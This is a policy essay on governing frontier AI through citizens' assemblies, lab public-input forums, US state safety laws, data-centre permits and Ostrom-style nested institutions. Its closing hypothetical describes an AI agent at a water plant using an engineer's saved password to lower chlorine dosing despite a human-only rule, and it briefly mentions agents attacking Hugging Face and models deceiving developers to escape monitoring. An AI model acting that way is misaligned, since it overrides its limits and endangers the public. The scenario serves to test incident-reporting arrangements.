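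Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", which means using a panel to make a policy look democratic without seriously considering what its members think. The panel's questions assumed that AI would be developed, so members could discuss how it should develop but not whether it should. The experts did not include critics from trade unions or digital-rights groups. When members were very critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed their choice of experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups and acknowledge that their method is somewhat subjective. But if they are right about the experts, the fault is serious, because organisers shouldn't choose evidence according to the opinions members are forming.

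Press Club Brussels Europe reports that the panel's members worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policies did not sufficiently reflect either concern. The panel first met more than two months after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act, too late to influence that law. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years, and presented the results on 25 May, about a month before the EU adopted it. A foreign ministry official had promised to pass the work on to politicians, a much weaker commitment than promising a reply to each message.

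Taiwan's exercise probably had more effect. In March 2024 its digital ministry and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people took part. They strongly supported making online platforms take more responsibility for fraudulent content. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove scam advertisements, with fines for those that don't. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the poll, credits the participants with shaping the law. The public was already complaining widely about fake celebrity advertisements, so the legislature might have acted anyway. But the ministry was part of a government that could turn the participants' proposals into law.

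The Swiss organisers had no such power. The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, whose views can be compared with those of the 40 assembly members. The centre summarises the result as *AI, good servant, bad master*, because people used AI heavily but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. A university can publish proposals on these subjects, but a government would have to adopt them.

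### The laboratories' experiments

An AI laboratory can act on public advice without waiting for a law. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, asked 1,000 people to help draft principles for a chatbot (also described in Tech Policy Press). Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's. They did not hear from experts or discuss the statements together, so the exercise was closer to an interactive survey than to an assembly.

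Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. It then trained one small model on this constitution and another on the company's own. The two were about equally capable, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models. The change was small, and Anthropic alone decided which principle to adopt.

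Meta has run larger exercises with Stanford's lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll held in October 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend of video discussions, participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human or use a person's past conversations. Meta chose the four countries, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials.

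The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious at first, but the gap between them and users usually narrowed. These changes in opinion don't show that Meta changed its chatbots.

The participants were probably not representative of the four countries in their experience with AI, although Chang and colleagues call them "highly representative". About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey in July 2023, only 18% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. The slight difference between the two questions is not enough to explain such a gap. The polling firm YouGov recruited from people who had signed up for online surveys, and only about 9% of those it interviewed took part. Weighting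 the results by age, sex and education would not fully correct for a group unusually interested in technology.

Meta's next forum covered India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations, provided users know about this and can control it. Meta took this as support for personalised AI, which it already planned to build.

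In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents with people from the United States and India. Participants accepted agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if an agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer says that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Clearer evidence that the companies listen would be a company dropping something it wanted to sell after participants rejected it.

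In *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta promises to disclose more about how it uses the results and to report back to participants. But by March 2026, the only specific product change Meta had named was a tool for muting people in its virtual worlds, which came from a forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta says public input can take time to influence decisions, which is a reasonable explanation for a forum held four months earlier, but less so for one held in 2023.

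The Collective Intelligence Project works on a wider scale through its Global Dialogues, which use an online system to translate and organise people's answers. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants in 2025, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000. In a reply to a reader, the project put one round at 1,000 people from around 70 countries, which fits the lower total better. That averages about 14 people per country, too few for a single round to show much about opinion in most of the countries it covers.

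According to the index, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but according to the annual review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives. These claims differ because a person could think that a chatbot would decide better and still not trust it with power. Only 28% said that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, and only about 34% trusted AI companies.

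The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It does not name a model or rule that changed as a result. It lists Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder. These ties may help it reach developers, but they are also a reason to seek outside confirmation of its influence.

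Its most practical idea is to turn public views into tests for AI models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with more than 70% agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. In another, it worked with local organisations before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections and found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical questions about voting. Developers can rerun such tests after changing a model to see whether it has improved, which is much harder with a broad statement that AI should be fair, but they can also ignore a bad score.

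### Whether advice needs an enforcer

Verhulst and Chwalisz are right that no global authority could impose an assembly's findings on a laboratory, but few national citizens' assemblies have their findings enforced either. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended that the country allow abortion. The assembly could not change the constitution, but parliament considered its advice and called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. The advice mattered because parliament had the power to act on it and had agreed to respond. A global assembly on AI could similarly advise a group of governments, or a laboratory that had promised to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation.

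Such a promise would work better for cheap recommendations than for expensive ones. Anthropic could add a principle on disability rights at little cost, but delaying a new model by three months might cost it billions of dollars. A laboratory might respond to an expensive recommendation by publishing a polite refusal and continuing as planned. An assembly therefore needs government backing more as its recommendations become more expensive for the laboratory.

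The complaint that global assemblies produce vague advice is less convincing, because vagueness seems to depend more on the question asked than on the size of the territory. Belgium's national panel also produced broad messages, because its organisers asked for "visions" and avoided specific instructions. Meta's participants in four countries voted on 38 concrete proposals.

Local assemblies can judge things that their members see, such as a hospital's use of AI, but an AI laboratory's decisions are harder for them to evaluate. A town's residents cannot inspect a training run and would have to rely on published assessments, which companies may have redacted. They could still discuss the value judgements involved. For example, Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model works on its successors would slow progress, including in medicine, but allow more time to find dangers. Experts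 can estimate both effects, but how much risk to accept is not a purely technical question.

None of the laboratories' forums described here asked the public to decide such a question. They dealt mainly with how products should behave once people use them. Even the forum on agents dealt with safeguards such as user approval, which is no help in an internal test with no user.

If 20 towns each asked 50 residents about the same waiting period, using the same evidence, the result would reflect the considered views of 1,000 people. Similar votes in 20 towns would be harder to dismiss as a local peculiarity than a vote in one. Somebody would still have to receive the results and act on them. Taiwan's advertising law suggests that a government can act on them even when the companies are foreign, since they must follow its rules to do business there. A small country has less influence over how a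 laboratory trains a model abroad, because the laboratory could leave that country's market.

The series of national assemblies on EU policy is therefore the most promising of the four alternatives for decisions about frontier AI. The EU is a large market, and its AI Office already has legal powers over laboratories. The assemblies would have to avoid the Belgian panel's mistakes by meeting before negotiators settle the law, hearing from critics as well as supporters, and getting a written answer to each recommendation.

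## State laws and data-centre permits

American states can fine AI laboratories, and towns can refuse them the land or water their data centres need, whereas citizens' assemblies can only advise them. States and towns have used these powers, while Congress has not yet required laboratories even to report incidents.

### Three laws from one template

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York then amended its RAISE Act to match much of it, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a "core regulatory template". In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing.

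The table follows the text of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, it uses the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
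| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds as California | Organisations that assess or audit AI |
| What companies publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Nothing new from laboratories |
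| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | None |
| Who audits | No audit required | No audit required | An independent auditor, every year | Approved bodies, if a company invites them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None for declining an assessment |
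| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | January 2027 for SB 813 |

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. A large company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company chooses its own thresholds and can legally change them, even to loosen them, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

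Companies have to report only certain kinds of incident. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must report actual harm from such a risk, and any death or injury that follows the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a much greater catastrophic risk.

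OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified as a reportable incident. No injury or billion-dollar loss is publicly known. The rule on deception excludes tests designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test falls under that exclusion. If the attack did qualify, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. New York's would have been 23 July at the latest, because the 72 hours start once a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

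A report might still not reach the people who use the model. Officials in California and Illinois may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies, but those states' laws do not mention cities or hospitals. New York's office may send it to "other governmental entities", which could include a city. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary. California's first summary is due in January 2027.

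Illinois goes furthest in requiring checks on laboratories. The auditor may have no financial interest in the laboratory, must see unredacted documents and can't be paid according to the result. But the laboratory chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit mainly tests whether the laboratory followed the law and its own framework, so one that followed a weak framework could still pass.

California has started by developing a supply of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for what Senator McNerney's office calls Independent Verification Organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires laboratories to hire an auditor, but they could make such a requirement easier to introduce later, since a state can hardly require annual audits if nobody is qualified to do them.

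The penalties are small for companies of this size. The EU's maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in sales. An American state could demand at most $3 million for a single repeat violation. A fine like this would barely change the payoff from racing in the earlier illustration. A public lawsuit by an attorney general might worry a company more, especially if it has shareholders to answer to.

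New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The payments give regulators an income that doesn't depend on a laboratory's goodwill. But the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day in both states, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid costs. Neither law lets officials reject a model because it is dangerous, and none of the three laws lets a state stop a training run.

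### When one state's rule applies everywhere

A laboratory usually trains one model for all its customers, so a biological-risk test it runs to comply with California law also covers users in Ohio. It publishes its framework on a public website. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can include the required details in the model card it may already publish. Withholding this information from people in other states would take more work than sharing it.

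A state rule about a product feature is less likely to affect other states. Suppose a feature earns a company $50 million a year across the United States, and Illinois, with about 4% of the population, bans it. Switching it off in Illinois costs about $2 million a year in sales, while switching it off everywhere costs $50 million. The company will comply only in Illinois unless separating customers there costs more than the $48 million difference. An audit of the whole company costs the same however many states benefit from it, so its effects are more likely to reach other states.

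Reporting duties spread less easily to other states. New York's 72-hour report goes to an office in New York, and officials in Ohio have no right to see it. A company can also formally comply with a rule without changing its main decisions, as Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing with its framework for California.

States can also copy one another. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Copying between countries has been harder. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt the EU's standards, has yet to appear in AI. Many governments that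 might have followed the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. American states have the advantage of sharing a legal system and being home to most of the relevant companies.

### Cities and the New York hearing

California and Illinois reserve the regulation of frontier AI safety for the state. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois law makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power. Los Angeles and Chicago can still set terms for the AI they buy, but they can't write their own safety rules for developers such as OpenAI. The White House wants Congress to impose similar limits on the states.

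The amended RAISE Act contains no such clause, so New York City may have more room to act, although a court could still find that state law preempts local law. The city council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October 2026, with witnesses from the laboratories and recently departed employees. A hearing imposes no duty on a laboratory, but it can put evidence on the public record, which matters when state incident reports are confidential. Former employees may also speak more freely than the approved interviewees in OpenAI's assessment programme. The council could then apply what it learned to the city's own contracts or press the state legislature for a stronger law.

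### The dispute over preemption

The first big attempt to override state AI laws failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposal by Senator Ted Cruz. The proposal would have cut funding to states that enforced AI regulations over a ten-year period (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Alan Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes broad preemption.

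The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already overridden where they conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

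Pressure on a state can weaken its AI law without a court ruling. SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, which covered discrimination and other harms from automated decisions. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

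In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June that would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI for three years. In return, licensed auditors would have checked large laboratories every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. This penalty is much tougher than those in the state laws the bill would have displaced, but the federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

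Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan has since rewritten the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, an approach called floor preemption. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

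A federal floor could be hard to apply. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits. Illinois has a slower deadline but requires an annual audit, so it would be unclear whether its law as a whole is stronger or weaker. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would solve this, because companies would follow the federal deadline and still undergo the Illinois audit.

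Opponents of a patchwork of state laws argue that companies serving the whole country must satisfy many sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, told the panel covered by Keith that states might define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties. Small firms would find this most expensive and might withdraw from some states. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White see New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15-day deadline.

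This argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for the frontier laws. A company with over $500 million in revenue has the resources to meet the shortest deadline in every state, and the heaviest duties don't apply to smaller companies. The three definitions of a frontier model are also nearly identical. All three laws allow for a national standard by letting officials accept an equivalent federal reporting rule. Illinois would accept a federal system in place of its whole law only if that system also required comparable audits.

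Supporters of state laws say states can try different approaches and show Congress which ones work. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and said three years without new state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but keep state power over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

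The state laws are similar, however, so researchers can learn only a limited amount by comparing them. Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful difference so far, because researchers could compare what the public learns about a laboratory before and after audits begin in 2028. A three-year freeze that covered existing laws would prevent this comparison, but a rule that barred only new duties might allow it.

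As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides the state frontier laws. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted. Fiefia and Butler both doubt that a comprehensive federal law will pass within a year, and Schruers expects only some movement, so the state laws will probably have time to take effect.

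### Local power over land, water and electricity

The White House's March 2026 framework would bar states from regulating AI development but recommends that Congress not interfere with local decisions on where to build data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

A council can refuse to rezone farmland, attach conditions on noise, or impose a moratorium while it writes rules. A city that owns the water supply can refuse a connection. Electricity usually involves a utility company and state regulators, so a town has less control over it unless it owns the utility.

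In August 2026, Texas paused approvals for data centres to join its grid. The state is largely free of federal control over connections because most of its grid is separate from the rest of the country's. A 2025 law had already set terms for very large users, generally those needing at least 75 megawatts. They must help pay for the connection, disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and accept power cuts during an emergency on the grid. These terms address residents' common demands for reliable power and for bills that don't cover a technology company's costs.

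A pause delays waiting projects but doesn't shut down those already connected. Developers can also try to avoid the queue by generating their own power, which several AI companies pledged to do in March. SpaceXAI's predecessor ran its first Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. Using turbines may protect other customers' supply, but it exposes people living nearby to exhaust.

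Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, had a more direct vote. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus there for OpenAI and Oracle, and the city agreed to a tax district that uses the extra property tax from the development to repay the cost of roads and pipes. Opponents worried about electricity, water and the lack of public say over the deal. In April 2026 voters approved a local measure that requires a referendum before the city creates another such district worth $10 million or more. The vote did not stop the campus, which was already under construction. It mainly affects future developers, who will have to persuade residents as well as the council if they want a district that large.

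### Whether a refusal slows frontier AI

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. Residents had objected to its demand for water and power in a desert and to the secrecy around the deal. The developer went ahead on the same site, outside the city limits, but conceded on water by switching to a cooling system that needed far less of it.

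Developers also often apply in several places for a data centre they intend to build once, which is why Texas asks about duplicate requests. So a refused application may not mean any computing power is lost. Laboratories rarely disclose which training run a planned site would serve, so a list of blocked projects can't show how much local opposition has slowed AI.

A simple calculation suggests that refusing one data-centre permit has a modest effect. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model for 90 days on five equal sites, and a county blocks one of them. With four-fifths of the computing power, the same run takes 90 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5 days, assuming the work divides neatly between sites. The delay is about three weeks, even if replacing the site takes a year. The laboratory could avoid the delay by diverting computing power from serving its paying customers.

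Many refusals at once would matter more than a single one, because they would make good sites scarce and expensive everywhere. This is possible after the November elections. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice. Many winning candidates had also promised to act on data centres. A pause across Texas removes more potential sites than a vote in one town, though some developers would respond by building abroad.

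Even a widespread shortage of data centres would be a crude way to control the pace of frontier AI. Residents usually object to noise, water use or power demand, and a hospital's cloud provider may need the same kind of building as an AI laboratory. A shortage could delay both, and the laboratory could probably pay more for the remaining sites. A council might instead approve a data centre on condition that its owner limits the models trained there. In Illinois, the state's exclusive power over frontier models would probably make that condition unlawful but leave the council free to limit noise.

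## Ways to connect the global and local levels

States and towns have some power over AI companies, but they can't learn much from a foreign government or send it a warning. The best-known theory of how separate authorities can handle a shared problem comes from Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on fisheries, forests and irrigation.

### Ostrom's case for many centres of authority

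Economists long expected people who share a pasture or a fishing ground to ruin it unless a government took control or a private owner bought it. Ostrom collected cases in which the users had instead made their own rules and kept to them. By 1990 she had identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- clear limits on the resource and on who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
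- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated breaches
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that recognises the users' right to make rules
- for larger systems, several layers of organisation, one inside another

The last feature is what she meant by nested institutions. In a big irrigation system, the farmers along one ditch might decide whose turn it is to take water. A committee might divide the canal's flow between the ditches, and a court might settle the disputes that the committee can't. A later review covered more than 100 studies of shared resources, and about two-thirds of them supported the eight features.

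*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes what can happen when a government ignores local rules. In Nepal, a new concrete and steel irrigation system replaced five that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees. Its designers had concentrated on the engineering and had not learned how the farmers shared water, and the system never reliably supplied more than two of the villages. A health ministry could make a similar mistake if it replaced its hospitals' own checks on AI with a single national form.

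Laboratory experiments helped explain why users cooperate. In one, eight people decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. The group earned the most if it put in 36 in total, but standard theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64. Players who couldn't communicate put in even more. Players who could talk face to face did much better, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines reached about 90% of the best possible result. The heads of AI laboratories can also talk to one another, but competition law restricts what they may agree to.

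Ostrom's early cases were limited in ways that matter for AI. Each resource lay within one country, had between 50 and 15,000 users and provided much of their income. She left out cases in which users could seriously harm outsiders or control a market, and a frontier laboratory might do both. Ostrom and colleagues add that cooperation is harder when the resource is large and complex, and when its users understand it differently or have very different interests. Hospitals that share reports about a faulty product meet the conditions that favor cooperation fairly well, but American and Chinese laboratories hardly meet them.

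Ostrom (2010) later extended the argument to climate change in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, arguing that cities, states and firms should cut emissions without waiting for a treaty. They would often benefit directly, such as through cleaner air or lower energy bills, and could learn from one another's mistakes. Larger authorities would deal with problems that small ones can't, such as local bullies and people who refuse to contribute. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom added that a policy adopted only at the global level was unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and firms, though she still considered an international treaty necessary.

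### Three plans that apply the idea to AI

Laboratories' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies neglect how laboratories, governments and the operators of essential services would work together if prevention failed. Everyone would benefit from better preparation, but the few organisations that prepared would bear the cost, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, players invested far less in avoiding a catastrophe when they didn't know how close it was.

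Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry (SRR), a collection of plans that organisations write before an emergency. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios, such as an AI agent that spreads through a cloud provider's systems.
2. Laboratories, cloud providers, essential services and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
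3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The organisations rehearse together, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Suppose a cloud provider plans to disconnect infected customers within ten minutes, while a power company that uses the cloud needs two hours to bring in enough staff for manual control. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they could cause a blackout. The registry would reveal the conflict in time to fix it.

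Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out. Mengesha would discourage this by tying government contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation to the quality of the plans. Organisations might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. These incentives need an authority with money and legal powers, so the full registry would be far from voluntary. A basic version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. A city, its utilities and its hospitals could try that now, although without the model's developer taking part, they would have to guess how it would respond.

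*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing power over AI much as the American constitution divides it between the federal government and the states. Central bodies could demand evidence from AI companies and would ban AI from certain decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Communities could refuse an AI system in their area after an assessment of its effects. At the global level, countries would coordinate on catastrophic risks, basic rights and compatible rules, but otherwise be free to differ.

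The plan rests on the idea that the most advanced AI systems now act as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and companies. Its division of work makes sense even if one rejects that idea. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave open who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. They also designed the plan for liberal democracies with market economies, so it has little to offer on China. The local veto would cover only the use of AI, not its training.

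In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) look for ways to make different AI rules work together. They wrote it for CEIMIA, a Montreal research centre, with money from Google's charitable arm. They compare AI rules to shipping container standards. Countries can drive on different sides of the road and set different speed limits, as long as the same container fits their lorries, trains and ships. Similarly, two countries could keep different AI laws but accept the same test report.

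Compatible rules would help small suppliers in particular, because large companies can more easily afford to build a separate version for each country. But AI rules are harder to standardize than container sizes, which anyone can measure, because two governments may disagree about whether an AI failure is serious. Compatible rules can also be weak, since ten countries could all accept the same weak test. Faveri and colleagues note that no central body has the authority or capacity to coordinate AI rules, and they expect loose networks to continue governing AI.

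### Five links between the levels

These plans and the earlier cases suggest five ways to connect local institutions with national and global ones.

| Link | Who must act | What exists | What is missing or only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports passed upward | Users, suppliers and laboratories | Some American states and the EU require reports from developers | An American duty on users and suppliers, and a federal office to receive reports |
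| Warnings passed downward | Laboratories, national agencies and industry groups | Cybersecurity alerts | A similar system for AI faults, and a working US–China channel |
| Shared test results | Testing institutes and public buyers | Joint tests by national institutes, and shared collections of tools and fact sheets | A regular exchange between the institutes and local buyers |
| Common contract terms | Public buyers and suppliers | Templates from the GovAI Coalition, the EU and Australia | Wide use of terms that pass on laboratories' warnings |
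| Local seats in global bodies | The UN, the testing institutes and city networks | Observer status for local governments at UN climate talks | Seats at the UN's AI dialogue or in the institutes' network |

**Local organisations could pass reports of AI failures upward.** A hospital or utility would keep a list of its AI systems and name someone to report failures. That person should write to both the supplier and the national institute, because a supplier that fears losing customers might not pass the report on. The EU will require much of this reporting from December 2027, when organisations that use high-risk AI, including some systems that help run water supplies, must tell the supplier and then the authorities about serious incidents.

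One way to connect the two levels is for an institute to pass warnings down to small organisations. It would turn a technical finding into instructions they can follow, such as which product to switch off and how to work without it. It would also need to know which products contain the faulty model, including those that use it under another name.

**Shared test results.** National institutes would publish their test results in a form that a city's purchasing officer can use. They already run joint tests, but mainly for specialists. Cities would send the institutes cases that city systems got wrong, with personal details removed, so that the institutes could add them to their tests. The institutes need these cases because researchers in London are unlikely to think of every question that a tenant in Glasgow might ask a housing chatbot.

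**Common contract terms.** This link is the most advanced and could support the other four. A contract can require suppliers to pass on laboratories' warnings, name the underlying model, and let the buyer share information about failures. The last term is easy to forget, but without it a confidentiality clause could stop a utility from warning its neighbours.

**Local seats in global bodies.** City networks would choose delegates, and the global body would give them time to speak and would reply to their proposals. At the UN climate talks, a group representing local governments has been a non-voting observer since 1995. The EU goes further by requiring its lawmakers to consult a committee of local and regional politicians on subjects such as health and transport, although they may ignore its advice. The seats would be most useful where cities have evidence that national governments lack,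 such as evidence of everyday failures in public-service AI.

### A fault at a water utility

Suppose that in spring 2027 a city of 60,000 people in New York State uses an AI agent to help run its water plant, which draws from a river. A small supplier built the agent on a frontier laboratory's model and has sold it to 200 utilities in several countries. The agent may recommend a change to the chlorine dose, but only a human operator may make one.

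One night, while trying to meet a cost target, the agent finds an engineer's saved password and uses it to lower the chlorine dose. The chlorine in the water leaving the plant falls to 0.15 milligrams per litre and stays there for three hours until an operator notices and restores it, and nobody falls ill.

**The utility tells the state.** Federal drinking-water rules already require this by the end of the next business day when chlorine at such a plant falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. But the requirement is about the water, so the notice could be complete without mentioning AI.

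A 2022 law also provides for operators of essential services to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, under rules that CISA must write. Congress had intruders in mind and defined an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority". Lawyers could argue over whether that covers the actions of an AI agent that the operator itself installed.

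**The supplier and the laboratory investigate.** The utility has to tell the supplier only if their contract requires it, and the supplier has to tell the laboratory only if a separate contract does. New York's RAISE Act will be in force by then, but it probably wouldn't require the laboratory to report this case. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer.

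**The case reaches a national institute.** No rule requires anyone to forward the state's chlorine notice to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but an engineer at the utility might email the centre anyway. Its staff could ask the laboratory for the model and the agent's logs, but they couldn't force it to provide them.

**The institute judges how serious the incident is.** Governments have no agreed scale for AI incidents. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events, which lets countries compare them quickly. That scale also covers failed safeguards, so a near miss can receive a rating even if no radiation escapes.

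An AI version could work in the same way. The chlorine incident would rate low for harm, but higher for the broken safeguard and for the number of places where it could happen again. A simple rule might be to warn other countries that use the same product when an AI system gets round a safeguard in an essential service. The chlorine incident would trigger a warning, but a chatbot that gave one customer the wrong bill would not.

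**The institute warns a foreign government.** Some of the 200 utilities are in Britain. The American and British institutes belong to the same international network, so their staff can contact each other, but the network doesn't require them to exchange incident reports. If a Chinese utility used the agent, officials would need the planned incident channel, which was not yet working when Trump and Xi met in November 2026.

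Suppose the British institute gets the warning and tests the agent. It finds that the agent looks for saved passwords whenever its cost target conflicts with its permissions. A British water company then checks its logs and discovers that the agent tried this a month earlier and failed. British rules require large water companies to report incidents that significantly disrupt supply, so the company had no duty to report the failed attempt.

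**The warning reaches other utilities.** The British institute sends its results to the US government. CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads federal work on water system security, then tell American utilities to delete saved passwords and stop the agent from changing any settings.

National agencies already warn local utilities about cyberattacks. In November 2023, hackers took over a control device at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Within days, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an alert telling other utilities how to protect the same type of device. An alert about an AI agent could use the same mailing lists, but it would miss any utility that had bought the agent under another name. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and many small ones have nobody who works on computer security.

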